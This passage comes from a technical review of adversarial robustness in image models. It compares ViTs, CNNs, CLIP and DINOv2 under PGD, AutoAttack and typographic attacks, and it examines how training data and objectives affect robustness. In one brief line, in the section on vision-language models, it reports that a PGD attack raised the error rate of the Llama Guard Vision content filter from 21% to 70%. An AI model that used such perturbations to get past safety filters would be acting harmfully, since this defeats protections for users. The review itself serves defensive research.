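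The table gives some of their results at 0.001, from the later, reviewed version of the paper. "None" means the developers trained the network on ImageNet alone.

| Network | Parameters | Pretraining images | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-50 | 25M | none | 77.6% | 28.2% | 13.2% |
| ResNeXt-50, semi-supervised | 25M | 100M | 80.3% | 23.0% | 6.5% |
| ResNet-50, semi-supervised | 26M | 940M | 81.2% | 24.7% | 8.1% |
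| ViT-B/16, DeiT recipe | 87M | none | 81.3% | 46.6% | 20.4% |
| ViT-B/16, original recipe | 87M | 14M | 75.7% | 48.9% | 39.8% |
| ViT-B/16, distilled DeiT recipe | 87M | none | 81.8% | 55.6% | 42.7% |
| ViT-B/16, SAM recipe | 87M | none | 76.7% | 63.4% | 59.8% |

The first two rows compare nearly identical convolutional networks (ResNeXt is a variant of ResNet). Pretraining on 100 million images raised clean accuracy by 2.7 points but halved accuracy under AutoAttack. A ResNet-50 pretrained on 940 million images was also less robust than the ResNeXt-50 without pretraining. Shao and colleagues took these results as evidence that pretraining "in its current form" may not improve adversarial robustness. The pretrained networks were also trained differently, partly on images without human labels, so dataset size wasn't the only difference.

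The four ViTs show how much the training recipe can matter on its own. They share an architecture. DeiT is a recipe that relies on heavy data augmentation (random alterations to the training images), and its distilled version also trains the ViT to imitate a convolutional network. The SAM recipe uses sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights $w$ whose loss stays low even after the worst small change $\nu$ to the weights themselves:

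$$\min_{w} \; \max_{\|\nu\|_2 \le \rho} \; L(w+\nu).$$

SAM resembles adversarial training, except that it perturbs the weights instead of the image. Under AutoAttack, the three ViTs trained on ImageNet alone range from 20.4% to 59.8% accuracy, and the one pretrained on 14 million images falls within that range, at 39.8%. At a budget of 0.003, the SAM version kept 26.0% accuracy and the pretrained one 5.4%. Developers who switch to a larger dataset often change the training recipe too, and a new recipe can evidently produce a difference this large without any new images.

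### Where the two groups agree

Shao and colleagues' results agree well with Bhojanapalli and colleagues' earlier numbers, given that the groups used different copies of the weights and different image sizes. Both groups tested ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues' budget of 1/255 (about 0.0039) lies between two of Shao and colleagues' budgets, 0.003 and 0.005. For ViT-L/16, Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured 16.2% accuracy under PGD, and Shao and colleagues measured 23.4% at 0.003 and 9.9% at 0.005. For ViT-B/16, the corresponding figures are 10.3%, 14.6% and 6.0%.

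Under AutoAttack, however, Shao and colleagues' ViT-L/16 scored only 8.5% at 0.003 and 1.0% at 0.005. If Bhojanapalli and colleagues had used it, their 16.2% would probably have dropped to between 1.0% and 8.5%, and their whole table might have been too close to zero to show any trend.

AutoAttack can also change which network ranks as more robust. Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows of the image, scored 40.0% under PGD at a budget of 0.001, compared with 24.9% for ResNet-18. Under AutoAttack, Swin dropped to 7.9% and ResNet-18 to 14.3%. Trends measured only with PGD, like those in Bhojanapalli and colleagues' table, may therefore not hold under a stronger attack.

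The disagreement about pretraining probably comes mostly from the choice of networks. Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared versions of the same network that differed mainly in the dataset, and their ResNets had at least 45 million parameters. The pretrained convolutional networks in Shao and colleagues' comparison were about half that size and were trained with a semi-supervised method. With perturbations of 0.003, all three convolutional networks in the table above scored about 3% under PGD, so a benefit from pretraining would have been hard to see. With perturbations of 0.001, a benefit would have been easier to see, but pretraining made the scores worse.

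Later work also suggests that the effect of data depends on the architecture. Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that pretraining on ImageNet-21k made ordinary ViTs more robust but Swin transformers less so. Standard pretraining on more data doesn't clearly help even when adversarial fine-tuning follows. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) found that ImageNet-21k was no better than ImageNet as a starting point.

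### Small, medium and large ViTs

In *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021) compared three ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet: ViT-S (49 million parameters), ViT-B (87 million) and ViT-L (304 million). They ran the attacks on 1,000 images that every network in the study classified correctly.

The smallest ViT was the most robust network in the study under PGD at 1/255. It also came first under AutoAttack and under universal perturbations, where the attacker must use one pattern for all images. ViT-L did better than ViT-S under three other attacks:

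- FGSM
- a version of PGD that limits the sum of all the changes and not the largest one
- the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for a successful perturbation with a small $\ell_2$ norm

Aldahdooh and colleagues concluded that a larger model is not necessarily more robust. At 4/255, PGD caused errors on 98.4% to 100% of the images for all ten networks, large and small.

This seems to contradict Bhojanapalli and colleagues, who found that larger models tend to be more robust, but they didn't test ViT-S. Both studies found that, with ImageNet-21k pretraining, ViT-L is more robust than ViT-B under PGD. In Shao and colleagues' tests, ViT-L scored 55.1% and ViT-B scored 48.9% at a budget of 0.001. The odd result is the strong performance of their smallest network, ViT-S, which scored 55.4%.

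The training recipe may explain that. The researchers who introduced the ViT released ViT-B and ViT-L, while ViT-S came from a separate software library. ViT-S also has an unusual design with only eight layers. Its makers may well have trained it differently, so comparing it with the other two is a poor test of the effect of size.

The DeiT family gives a better test of model size, because its three members share a recipe and use no extra pretraining data. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation size of 0.001, Shao and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 23.4% for the model with 6 million parameters, 30.2% for 22 million and 20.4% for 87 million. Clean accuracy rose with size, from 72.3% to 81.3%. This fits Bhojanapalli and colleagues' results, in which larger ViTs were no more robust when trained only on ImageNet.

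The comparison between model sizes also depends on the attack budget. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.001, Shao and colleagues' ViT-S scored 48.1% and ViT-L 46.6%, a difference within sampling error. At 0.003, ViT-S scored 6.0% and ViT-L 8.5%, a difference of about two standard errors.

### From 1.2 million to 22 billion images

The 2021 studies covered at most a few dozen networks and fewer than a billion images. In 2025, Zimmerli extended the range to 22 billion images, using the 36 models and six kinds of gradient-free, unbounded test described earlier. Zimmerli averaged each model's attack success rate (ASR) within each kind of test, then averaged the six results.

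The data formula is

$$\text{ASR} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{number of images}),$$

where ASR is a percentage. For 1.2 million images, the logarithm is 6.08 and the predicted success rate is 36.3%. For 22 billion images, the logarithm is 10.34 and the prediction is 22.8%. So a dataset about 18,000 times larger lowers the success rate by 13.5 percentage points. Halving the rate from 36.3% would take roughly 670 billion images, about 30 times as many as the largest dataset in the study.

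The corresponding formula for parameters has a slope of 13.39, so each doubling of model size lowers the success rate by about four points. Formulas that predict performance from size are called scaling laws. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) had earlier fitted such laws for adversarial training in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, whereas Zimmerli's models had mostly ordinary training.

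Neither of Zimmerli's formulas separates data from model size. Developers tend to give bigger models more data, and across the 36 models the correlation between the two was 0.59. Zimmerli therefore also fitted both together:

$$\text{ASR} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters}).$$

The effect of data almost disappears. Going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images now lowers the attack success rate by only two points if model size stays the same. The effect of parameter count barely changes.

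Most of the benefit that the simple formula attributes to data comes from the larger models that tend to be trained on more data. In Zimmerli's list, models with ten times more data have about 1.6 times more parameters on average. By the joint formula, that increase in size adds $12.53 \times \log_{10} 1.6$, or about 2.6 points. Adding the 0.46 points for the data itself gives roughly the 3.16 points of the simple formula.

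The joint formula may understate the effect of data, however, because it is fitted across models with very different architectures and training recipes. Comparisons within one family show a larger benefit. In MetaCLIP, a version of CLIP with openly documented data, the average attack success rate was 27.1% for a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs and 24.3% for one with the same architecture trained on 2.5 billion. That is a drop of 3.5 points per tenfold increase in data, close to the simple formula's estimate. But the model with more data did worse against two of the densest geometric masks (patterns of shapes laid over the image).

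Models trained on equal amounts of data can still score differently. Two more CLIP models of the same size each learned from about two billion image-text pairs, but one scored 24.0% and the other 18.5%. Zimmerli attributes the gap to how the developers selected their images, though the developers may have differed in other ways too. The study's best result, 10.3%, came from the largest DINOv2 model, which Meta trained without labels on 142 million carefully selected images. Models trained on roughly 155 times as much data came close to that result but did not match it.

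### How much did the training objective matter?

Zimmerli gives conflicting answers. The abstract lists training objectives among the factors that play "a more decisive role than raw scale". According to the introduction, however, the type of training has minimal impact compared with model size and data quality, and the conclusion also describes its effect as limited.

The averages fit the introduction better. Attacks succeeded 34.3% of the time against supervised models, 28.4% against self-supervised models and 27.9% against contrastive models, a group that here includes CLIP and other image-text models. Success rates varied widely within each group and overlapped a good deal between groups.

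The groups also differ in size. The contrastive models in the study averaged about 340 million parameters and the supervised models about 110 million (using geometric means, because the formula is logarithmic). According to the joint formula, that difference alone should lower the attack success rate by about six points. The observed gap is 6.4 points, so size could account for nearly all of it. Self-supervised models did better than expected for their size, but that group includes four DINOv2 models trained on unusually well-chosen data.

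This calculation can't prove that the objective is irrelevant. Zimmerli fitted the formula to the same 36 models without including the objective, so the estimated effect of size could include any real benefit of contrastive training. Separating the two would take models of equal size, trained on the same images with different objectives.

### The same models under a gradient attack

Zimmerli recommends repeating the study with gradient-based attacks to see whether the trends hold. Some results already exist for DINOv2, and they look very different. In *Beyond Classification* (2025), the smallest DINOv2 model was robust to blur, JPEG compression and loss of colour, but ordinary PGD severely degraded its performance.

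Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, attacked three DINOv2 models with 21 million, 86 million and 300 million parameters, all trained on the same dataset. The task was image retrieval, where the model has to find photographs of the same building by comparing features. The attacker ran 50 steps of PGD, with changes to each pixel value limited to 3/255, to push the features of each altered image as far as possible from those of the original. The steps added up to four times that limit, so unlike in the 2021 tests, a pixel value could change direction and still reach the limit.

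The retrieval score is mean average precision, which is 100% when the model ranks every correct photograph above all the others. Without an attack, the three models scored 84.5%, 88.2% and 88.9%. Under PGD, all three scored 0.46%. Under a different attack, designed to still work after changes to the image such as resizing, they scored 0.6%, 0.9% and 1.6%. Belousov and colleagues concluded that larger capacity alone offers no protection.

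That is clearly true at this budget, but scores this close to zero can't show whether the largest model would resist smaller perturbations better. In Shao and colleagues' tests, networks differed widely at perturbations of a quarter of a brightness level but no longer differed at two and a half levels, slightly less than the budget here.

Size did help DINOv2 in another part of the experiment. Belousov and colleagues tried to destroy the perturbations by reducing each colour channel to three brightness levels and spreading the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels. On images without an attack, the smallest model lost 7.3 points and the largest lost 0.3. When the attack didn't account for the defence, the largest model recovered to 88.9% under the stronger attack and the smallest to 72.0%. The larger model handled coarse, grainy images much better, an ability closer to what Zimmerli's tests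 measure than to resistance to PGD.

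## Did training on 400 million image-text pairs make CLIP robust?

CLIP's training task was a matching game. For each image, CLIP had to pick the text that came with it out of 32,768 snippets, as OpenAI described it. To classify an image $x$ later on, CLIP scores the phrase $t_k$ for each class by the cosine of the angle between the phrase's features and the image's,

$$f_k(x) = \cos\big(\phi(x), \psi(t_k)\big),$$

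where $\phi$ is the image encoder and $\psi$ the text encoder. The highest score wins. *Robust CLIP* (2024) uses the same formula to define attacks on CLIP, in which the phrases stay fixed and the attacker changes only $x$.

CLIP was a natural model to attack in early 2021 because it differed from the usual ImageNet classifiers in both scale and objective, and it needed no fitting step that could hide the effects of pretraining. If either difference had been enough to produce stable features, attacks on CLIP should have been difficult.

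### Fort's attack and the wording of the labels

Fort attacked CLIP about a week after its release. CLIP classified 87.37% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly using only the ten class names. Fort then picked a wrong class for an image and changed the pixels step by step along the gradient to raise the probability CLIP gave that class. The probability usually passed 90% in fewer than 100 steps, and the altered images looked much like the originals.

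CLIP has adversarial examples, and a simple method finds them. This experiment doesn't show how fragile CLIP is, because Fort set no perturbation budget, let the attack run until it worked and gave no robust accuracy at any budget. Without a second model for comparison, it also can't show whether CLIP's scale or its objective helped a little, did nothing or made things worse.

Fort also changed the class names after the attack. He had altered a picture of an aeroplane so that CLIP labelled it "frog", and CLIP labelled it "toad" when that word replaced "frog". Another aeroplane, altered to match "deer", also matched "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers", though attacks carried over to such vague descriptions much less often. He concluded that the altered image resembles the whole concept of a deer to the model rather than exploiting a quirk of one label. A simpler explanation is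 that an image whose features have moved close to those of "frog" will also be close to those of "toad", because the text encoder presumably gives the two words similar features.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, found that some attacks that lower an image's similarity to a simple caption don't lower its similarity to more detailed descriptions. They perturbed images from six animal classes to reduce their similarity to "A photo of a" followed by the class name, then measured similarity with two richer methods. CuPL uses descriptions written by a language model, such as that a platypus looks like a beaver with a duck's bill. WCA compares such descriptions with separate patches of the image. The perturbations lowered the original score for every image, but they lowered the CuPL score for only 64.8% and the WCA score for 28.6%. Some images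 became more similar to the correct description.

This qualifies Fort's result without contradicting it. Fort moved images towards a particular wrong class, whereas Zhang and colleagues moved them away from one sentence about the right class. An image can move away from one sentence and stay as close as before to other descriptions of the same animal. Fort's attack also had no fixed size limit. Zhang and colleagues measured similarity rather than accuracy, and an image can become more similar to the right description but still be misclassified if its similarity to a wrong description increases more.

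Richer descriptions also offer little defence, because an attacker who knows the descriptions can lower an image's average similarity to all of them. Zhang and colleagues use such an attack to produce training images for adversarial fine-tuning.

### Stickers and written labels

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (March 2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues described a very different way to fool CLIP. They found units in the network that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, and used this to change CLIP's answers by adding text to photographs. In an automated test, they printed a word in eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The best of these "typographic attacks" succeeded 97% of the time and changed about 7% of the pixels. The word "trash" made CLIP answer "waste container" for 95.4% of photographs, and "meow" made it answer "Siamese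 cat" for 46.5%.

These attacks have little in common with adversarial perturbations. The writing is easy to see and changes a few pixels a lot, whereas a perturbation within a budget such as 1/255 changes many pixels very slightly. A typographic attack also doesn't need gradients or access to the weights, and OpenAI pointed out that it can be done with pen and paper.

Learning to match images with captions, however, probably made CLIP vulnerable to typographic attacks, a weakness that older classifiers mostly lack. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) added wrong class names to images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and found CLIP much more vulnerable than ordinary ImageNet classifiers, with an average performance drop of 34.7%. Captions often repeat words that appear in the picture, so matching them to images rewards reading far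 more than training only on labelled photographs does. *Dyslexify* (2026) traced the reading to particular attention heads, components that pass information between parts of the image, in the second half of CLIP's layers. Switching them off improved performance on a typographic test set by up to 22%.

The day after Goh and colleagues published, Fort's *Pixels still beat text* combined both kinds of attack. Fort pasted handwritten stickers with the correct class name onto all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. Small pixel changes could still make CLIP assign these images to any class he chose, about as easily as without the stickers.

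Fort later restricted the attack to parts of the image. Changing only the pixels around the sticker worked almost as well as attacking the whole image. When he changed only the sticker, CLIP could often still read the word under the same perturbation budget. He suggested this might be because the small sticker gives the attacker fewer pixels to change. As in January, he presented examples but no success rates, so we can't say how much harder the sticker was to attack.

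### CLIP and ImageNet classifiers under the same attacks

Wang, Jia and colleagues compared unmodified CLIP models with standard classifiers of the same architectures, which Fort's posts did not do, by attacking both on 1,000 ImageNet images. With a budget of 8/255, an iterative gradient attack similar to PGD reduced every CLIP model to 0% accuracy and the standard models to between 0% and 2.1%, so we can learn almost nothing from that budget about which is more robust.

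Two other measurements avoid this floor. DeepFool looks for the smallest change to an image that makes a model misclassify it. The table below shows the median size of that change for each model, converted into brightness levels. NES estimates gradients by querying the model with many slightly altered copies of an image. It is a weak attack, so even at 8/255 it leaves scores well above zero. The decline ratios in the last column are approximate because the clean accuracies come from a separate test.

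| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Median perturbation (DeepFool) | Accuracy under NES | Decline ratio under NES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | standard | 76.1% | 0.51 levels | 57.9% | 24% |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP | 59.9% | 0.05 levels | 30.5% | 49% |
| ResNet-101 | standard | 76.2% | 0.56 levels | 57.5% | 25% |
| ResNet-101 | CLIP | 62.3% | 0.08 levels | 36.2% | 42% |
| ViT-B/32 | standard | 78.7% | 1.25 levels | 72.0% | 9% |
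| ViT-B/32 | CLIP | 63.4% | 0.20 levels | 41.0% | 35% |
| ViT-B/16 | standard | 84.2% | 1.02 levels | 75.5% | 10% |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP | 66.9% | 0.23 levels | 42.8% | 36% |

CLIP did worse on both measures with all four architectures. For ResNet-50, CLIP's median perturbation was about a tenth as large, even though CLIP was trained on more than 300 times as many images.

The DeepFool column probably exaggerates the gap, because the median covers all the test images and an image that a model already gets wrong presumably counts as needing no change. CLIP's ResNet-50 gets 40% of the images wrong, so its overall median is only the 17th percentile among the images it gets right. For the standard ResNet-50, it is the 34th percentile. This difference might account for a factor of two, but hardly a factor of ten. The standard models also do better on the decline ratios, which allow for clean accuracy.

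The ResNets make the fairer comparison because the standard ViTs may have had extra pretraining. Wang, Jia and colleagues describe all the standard models as trained on ImageNet, but 84.2% is suspiciously high for a ViT-B/16 trained only on that dataset. Bhojanapalli and colleagues' ImageNet-only ViT-B/16 scored more than six points lower.

CLIP also differs from a standard classifier in its head, which comes from phrases instead of being learned from labelled ImageNet images. Wang, Jia and colleagues found that automatically learned phrases made almost no difference to robustness. But they didn't attack a linear probe fitted to CLIP's features on ImageNet, so some of the fragility could still come from using text as the head.

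CLIP looked better against perturbations that the attacker computed on a substitute network. In one such test, CLIP's ResNet-101 kept 56.7% accuracy and the standard ResNet-101 kept 51.7%, even though the standard one had much higher clean accuracy. If the substitute was another ImageNet classifier, its perturbations may simply have suited the standard ResNet better. An attacker with access to CLIP's weights can compute perturbations on CLIP itself.

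OpenAI also released larger versions of the CLIP ResNet-50, using about 4 and 16 times the computation, with the same pretraining data and objective. The decline ratio under NES fell from 49% for the original to 43% and 31% for the larger versions. This is some evidence that bigger CLIP models resist attack better, but the larger versions also take larger images, which makes it harder for NES to estimate the gradient. Even the largest version had a higher decline ratio than the standard ResNet-50 (31% against 24%) and a smaller median perturbation (0.13 brightness levels against 0.51).

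Zhang and colleagues tested a CLIP ViT-B/32 at 1/255 after ordinary fine-tuning on a small version of ImageNet, so their results don't exactly describe CLIP as OpenAI released it. On 15 other datasets, 100-step PGD reduced average accuracy from 52.7% to 6.6%. Accuracy fell from 93.8% to 40.0% on STL-10, which has ten easy classes, and to almost zero on a dataset of car models. *Robust CLIP* and *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) also describe the unmodified model as vulnerable. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports that versions with adversarially trained encoders keep much more accuracy under attack but lose some clean accuracy.

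Other training objectives don't necessarily avoid the problem. In *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023) perturbed images to move their features as far as possible from the originals, which requires no class names. Perturbations computed on CLIP also fooled systems built on DINOv2, which learned from images without text, and on SWAG, which learned from hashtags. Models with different objectives therefore seem to share some fragile features, although the attacks used several techniques to help them transfer.

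### Vision-language models in 2025

Many later systems connect an image encoder to a language model so that users can ask questions about pictures. LLaVA-1.5-13B, for example, feeds features from a CLIP encoder into a language model with 13 billion parameters. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, compared it with Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, which has a larger image encoder and much more training data. They ran PGD on 500 questions about photographs, with these results:

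| Budget | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

The attack was probably weak, so the large advantage in robustness that these models show over CLIP may not be real. In the last row, at 255/255, the attacker could set every pixel to any value and so replace the whole photograph, yet LLaVA still answered half the questions correctly. Some questions are easy to guess without seeing the picture, and the scoring was lenient, counting an answer as correct if it contained one of the reference answers. But guessing can't explain why LLaVA lost only 7 points at 2/255, when the CLIP encoders that Wang, Jia and colleagues tested usually failed at a fraction of one brightness level.

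Llama's scores barely change with the attack budget, which Athalye and colleagues list as a warning sign of masked gradients. Its score without an attack is also far below the 75.2% that Meta reports for the full dataset, a gap that Fox and colleagues attribute mainly to details of their set-up, such as how they formatted the questions. They concluded that Llama's accuracy fell less than LLaVA's, particularly at large budgets. At 8/255, however, Llama lost 23% of its clean accuracy and LLaVA only 10%. Neither ranking is reliable, because masked gradients may have weakened the attack and Llama's clean score is abnormally low.

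Fox and colleagues also describe two earlier, more informative results. In one study of several open models, including LLaVA, neither a larger language model nor a higher image resolution improved robustness. That makes sense if the perturbation has already corrupted the image features before they reach the language model. In the other study, Meta used PGD at 8/255 to attack Llama Guard Vision, a content filter related to Llama 3.2 Vision, and raised its rate of misclassifying harmful content from 21% to 70%.

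### Where CLIP's gains under distribution shift came from

CLIP's record on new kinds of image is much better. Besides its 35-point lead on sketches over a ResNet with equal ImageNet accuracy, CLIP is 6 points ahead on ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of photographs similar to ImageNet's, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. (The Stanford report names ResNet-50 as the other network. OpenAI's comparison used ResNet-101, which scores about 3 points higher on sketches.)

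Even a smaller CLIP model can handle distribution shift better than a standard model while being easier to attack. In Wang, Jia and colleagues' tests, CLIP's ResNet-50 classified 35.5% of sketches correctly, compared with 22.2% for the standard ResNet-50, although the standard model was 16 points better on ordinary ImageNet images. But a perturbation only a tenth as large as the standard model required was enough to make the CLIP model fail. The researchers suspect that some of the gain under distribution shift comes from overlap between CLIP's training images and the test sets.

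Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, investigated the cause with controlled experiments. A model with higher ImageNet accuracy usually does better on shifted images too, so they first fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts accuracy on the shifted images from accuracy on ImageNet, using ordinary ImageNet models. A model's "effective robustness" is how far it lies above that curve:

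$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big).$$

To isolate the effect of the objective, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They then trained one network to match the photographs with their text and another to predict the usual labels from the same images. Training on text gave no extra effective robustness. The CLIP-style network reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and 2.7% on sketches, roughly in line with ordinary ImageNet models.

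In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues used 15 million captioned photographs from another collection. They pretrained a network on the images alone with a contrastive loss, then fine-tuned it on class labels found by searching the captions for class names. This network used no language model, but its accuracy was similar to that of a network trained the way CLIP was. Earlier work had found that training on a random subset of the same data lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, which is evidence against dataset size as the cause. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's advantage comes almost entirely from its more diverse training images. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers use a wide variety of images without paying people to label them.

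Fang and colleagues tested only natural shifts, not adversarial attacks, but their method would suit the adversarial question well. Attacking the two networks trained on the same 463,622 photographs would show whether learning from captions makes features more fragile than learning from labels, which comparing CLIP with a standard ResNet can't show.

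## Do different standard objectives produce features of different robustness?

Researchers can test whether an objective makes features fragile by training networks on the same images with different objectives and attacking them all. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) did this in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*. They trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with ordinary supervised training, contrastive training without labels, and supervised contrastive training. Contrastive training without labels teaches a network to give similar features to altered copies of one image, and the supervised version extends this to all images with the same label.

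Each network trained for 1,000 passes through the data with the same image alterations, except that ordinary supervised training used milder colour changes. The scores below are averages over five training runs.

| Dataset | Objective | Clean accuracy | FGSM, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | Decline ratio under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | supervised | 95.4% | 29.6% | 18.6% | 81% |
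| CIFAR-10 | supervised contrastive | 95.5% | 38.8% | 24.3% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10 | contrastive, no labels | 92.7% | 26.8% | 13.7% | 85% |
| CIFAR-100 | supervised | 74.9% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 82% |
| CIFAR-100 | supervised contrastive | 76.3% | 12.6% | 11.9% | 84% |
| CIFAR-100 | contrastive, no labels | 68.9% | 9.4% | 8.7% | 87% |

The network trained without labels did worst on both datasets under every attack in this comparison. Its lower clean accuracy doesn't explain the result, because it also lost a larger share of its correct answers. Its decline ratio was modestly higher than that of ordinary supervised training, by four to six points.

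The gap disappears at larger perturbation budgets. At 8/255, PGD reduced the accuracy of both the supervised and the self-supervised network to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. Two methods that add adversarial perturbations to the contrastive loss kept about 40% accuracy at that budget, even under AutoAttack. Including adversarial perturbations in the loss therefore mattered far more than the choice between standard objectives.

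Gupta and colleagues found a larger gap in video. Two of the networks they trained to recognise human actions in short clips had almost the same clean accuracy on one dataset (59.4% with supervised training, 60.2% with a contrastive method). Under AutoAttack at 1/255, accuracy fell to 12.6% for the supervised network and 3.7% for the contrastive one.

### How the contrastive loss spreads features out

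SimCLR, the contrastive method in the CIFAR experiment, scales every list of features to length 1, so each image becomes a point on a sphere. For an image $x$, an altered copy $x^+$ and other images $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the loss is

$$L(x) = -\log \frac{s(x,x^+)}{s(x,x^+) + \sum_i s(x,x_i)}, \qquad s(a,b) = e^{g(a)\cdot g(b)/\tau},$$

where the constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the score $s$ rises with similarity. The loss falls when $x$ moves towards its copy or away from the other images. Differentiating the loss shows that the push away from $x_i$ is proportional to

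$$p_i = \frac{s(x,x_i)}{s(x,x^+) + \sum_j s(x,x_j)}.$$

The push is therefore strongest for the images whose features are most similar to those of $x$. If $x$ is a cat, many of those images will be other cats. Without labels, the software can't exclude them. In CIFAR-10, about a tenth of the images treated as different from $x$ belong to the same class. Gupta and colleagues call these false negatives.

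Contrastive training without labels pushes every image away from every other, so the images spread almost evenly over the sphere and each class covers a wide region bordering other classes. Supervised contrastive training pulls each class into a tight cluster. Gupta and colleagues divided the average distance between images of different classes by the average distance between images of the same class. At a ratio of 1, two cats would on average be as far apart as a cat and a truck. On CIFAR-10 the ratio was 1.98 for supervised contrastive training and 1.19 for contrastive training without labels.

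When classes occupy wide, adjoining regions of feature space, images tend to lie near a boundary, so a small change in their features can change the predicted class. Robustness also depends on how far a perturbation moves the features. If an image's features are a distance $d$ from the nearest boundary, and a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ moves them by at most $K\epsilon$, an attacker needs a perturbation of size at least $d/K$ to change the prediction. The distance ratio is a rough measure of $d$ but does not measure $K$, which the objective could also affect.

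Gupta and colleagues tested their explanation by no longer pushing $x$ away from images whose features were already very similar to its own, since these were probably false negatives. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 rose from 13.7% to 19.3%, about half the way to the supervised contrastive network's 24.3%. Two earlier methods of handling false negatives raised clean accuracy more, to about 95%, but they raised robust accuracy only to about 15%.

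If false negatives are the cause, the effect should shrink as the number of classes grows, because fewer of the other images share a class with $x$. The CIFAR results fit this prediction. Compared with supervised contrastive training, training without labels worsened the decline ratio by 11 points on CIFAR-10 but only three on CIFAR-100.

### Two studies of the same ImageNet networks

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so false negatives should matter even less there. Gupta and colleagues nevertheless found large gaps when they attacked networks that other groups had pretrained on ImageNet, and they concluded that contrastive networks are more fragile than supervised ones. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, attacked many of the same networks but concluded that self-supervised ones are generally more robust.

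The 2025 study's main comparison used eight ResNet-50s, all pretrained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet images. Only the supervised network used the labels. The other seven came from four kinds of training:

- SimCLR and MoCo v3 are contrastive.
- BYOL and DINO use self-distillation. The network learns to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself, which receives a different alteration of the same image. Neither method pushes different images apart.
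- SwAV sorts images into groups and keeps the groups equally full, which also spreads the features out.
- Barlow Twins and VICReg match the features of two altered copies while keeping the individual features uncorrelated with one another.

Four of these networks appear in both studies. The table compares their robust accuracy at a perturbation size of a quarter of one brightness level (0.25/255). Both studies used 40 steps of PGD, and the 2022 study also used AutoAttack.

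| ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | FGSM (2022) | FGSM (2025) | PGD (2022) | PGD (2025) | AutoAttack (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 74.6% | 39.4% | 39.4% | 32.6% | 39.8% | 17.3% |
| Supervised | 76.7% | 38.2% | 38.8% | 28.2% | 35.4% | 16.2% |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 23.4% | 24.7% | 11.7% | 26.7% | 10.8% |
| SimCLR | 69.0% | 24.3% | 24.3% | 10.9% | 26.8% | 4.4% |

The FGSM scores nearly match, but the PGD scores differ. In the 2025 study, three of the four networks did slightly better under PGD than under FGSM, although PGD should be the stronger attack. A likely cause is a step size too large for such a small budget. At 1/255, the 2025 version of PGD was the more damaging of the two.

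Despite this difference, the studies agree about these four networks. BYOL was slightly more robust than the supervised network, and SwAV and SimCLR were much less robust. SimCLR's disadvantage grew under AutoAttack, so weak attacks don't explain it.

The opposite conclusions come mostly from the extra networks in the 2025 study and from how it averaged its results. Çağatan and colleagues ran 34 attacks, counting variants. Of these, 18 computed a separate perturbation for each image and 16 used one universal perturbation for all images. The next table shows the average share of clean accuracy that each network lost, and its last column shows accuracy under 40-step PGD at 1/255.

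| ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Loss, separate perturbations | Loss, universal patterns | Loss, all attacks | PGD, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 74.6% | 54% | 36% | 46% | 0.8% |
| BYOL | 74.6% | 56% | 39% | 48% | 0.5% |
| VICReg | 71.3% | 54% | 42% | 48% | 1.2% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2% | 54% | 43% | 49% | 1.2% |
| SimCLR | 68.9% | 61% | 44% | 53% | 0.2% |
| Supervised | 76.1% | 59% | 50% | 55% | 0.3% |
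| DINO | 75.3% | 64% | 44% | 55% | 0.1% |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 63% | 50% | 57% | 0.1% |

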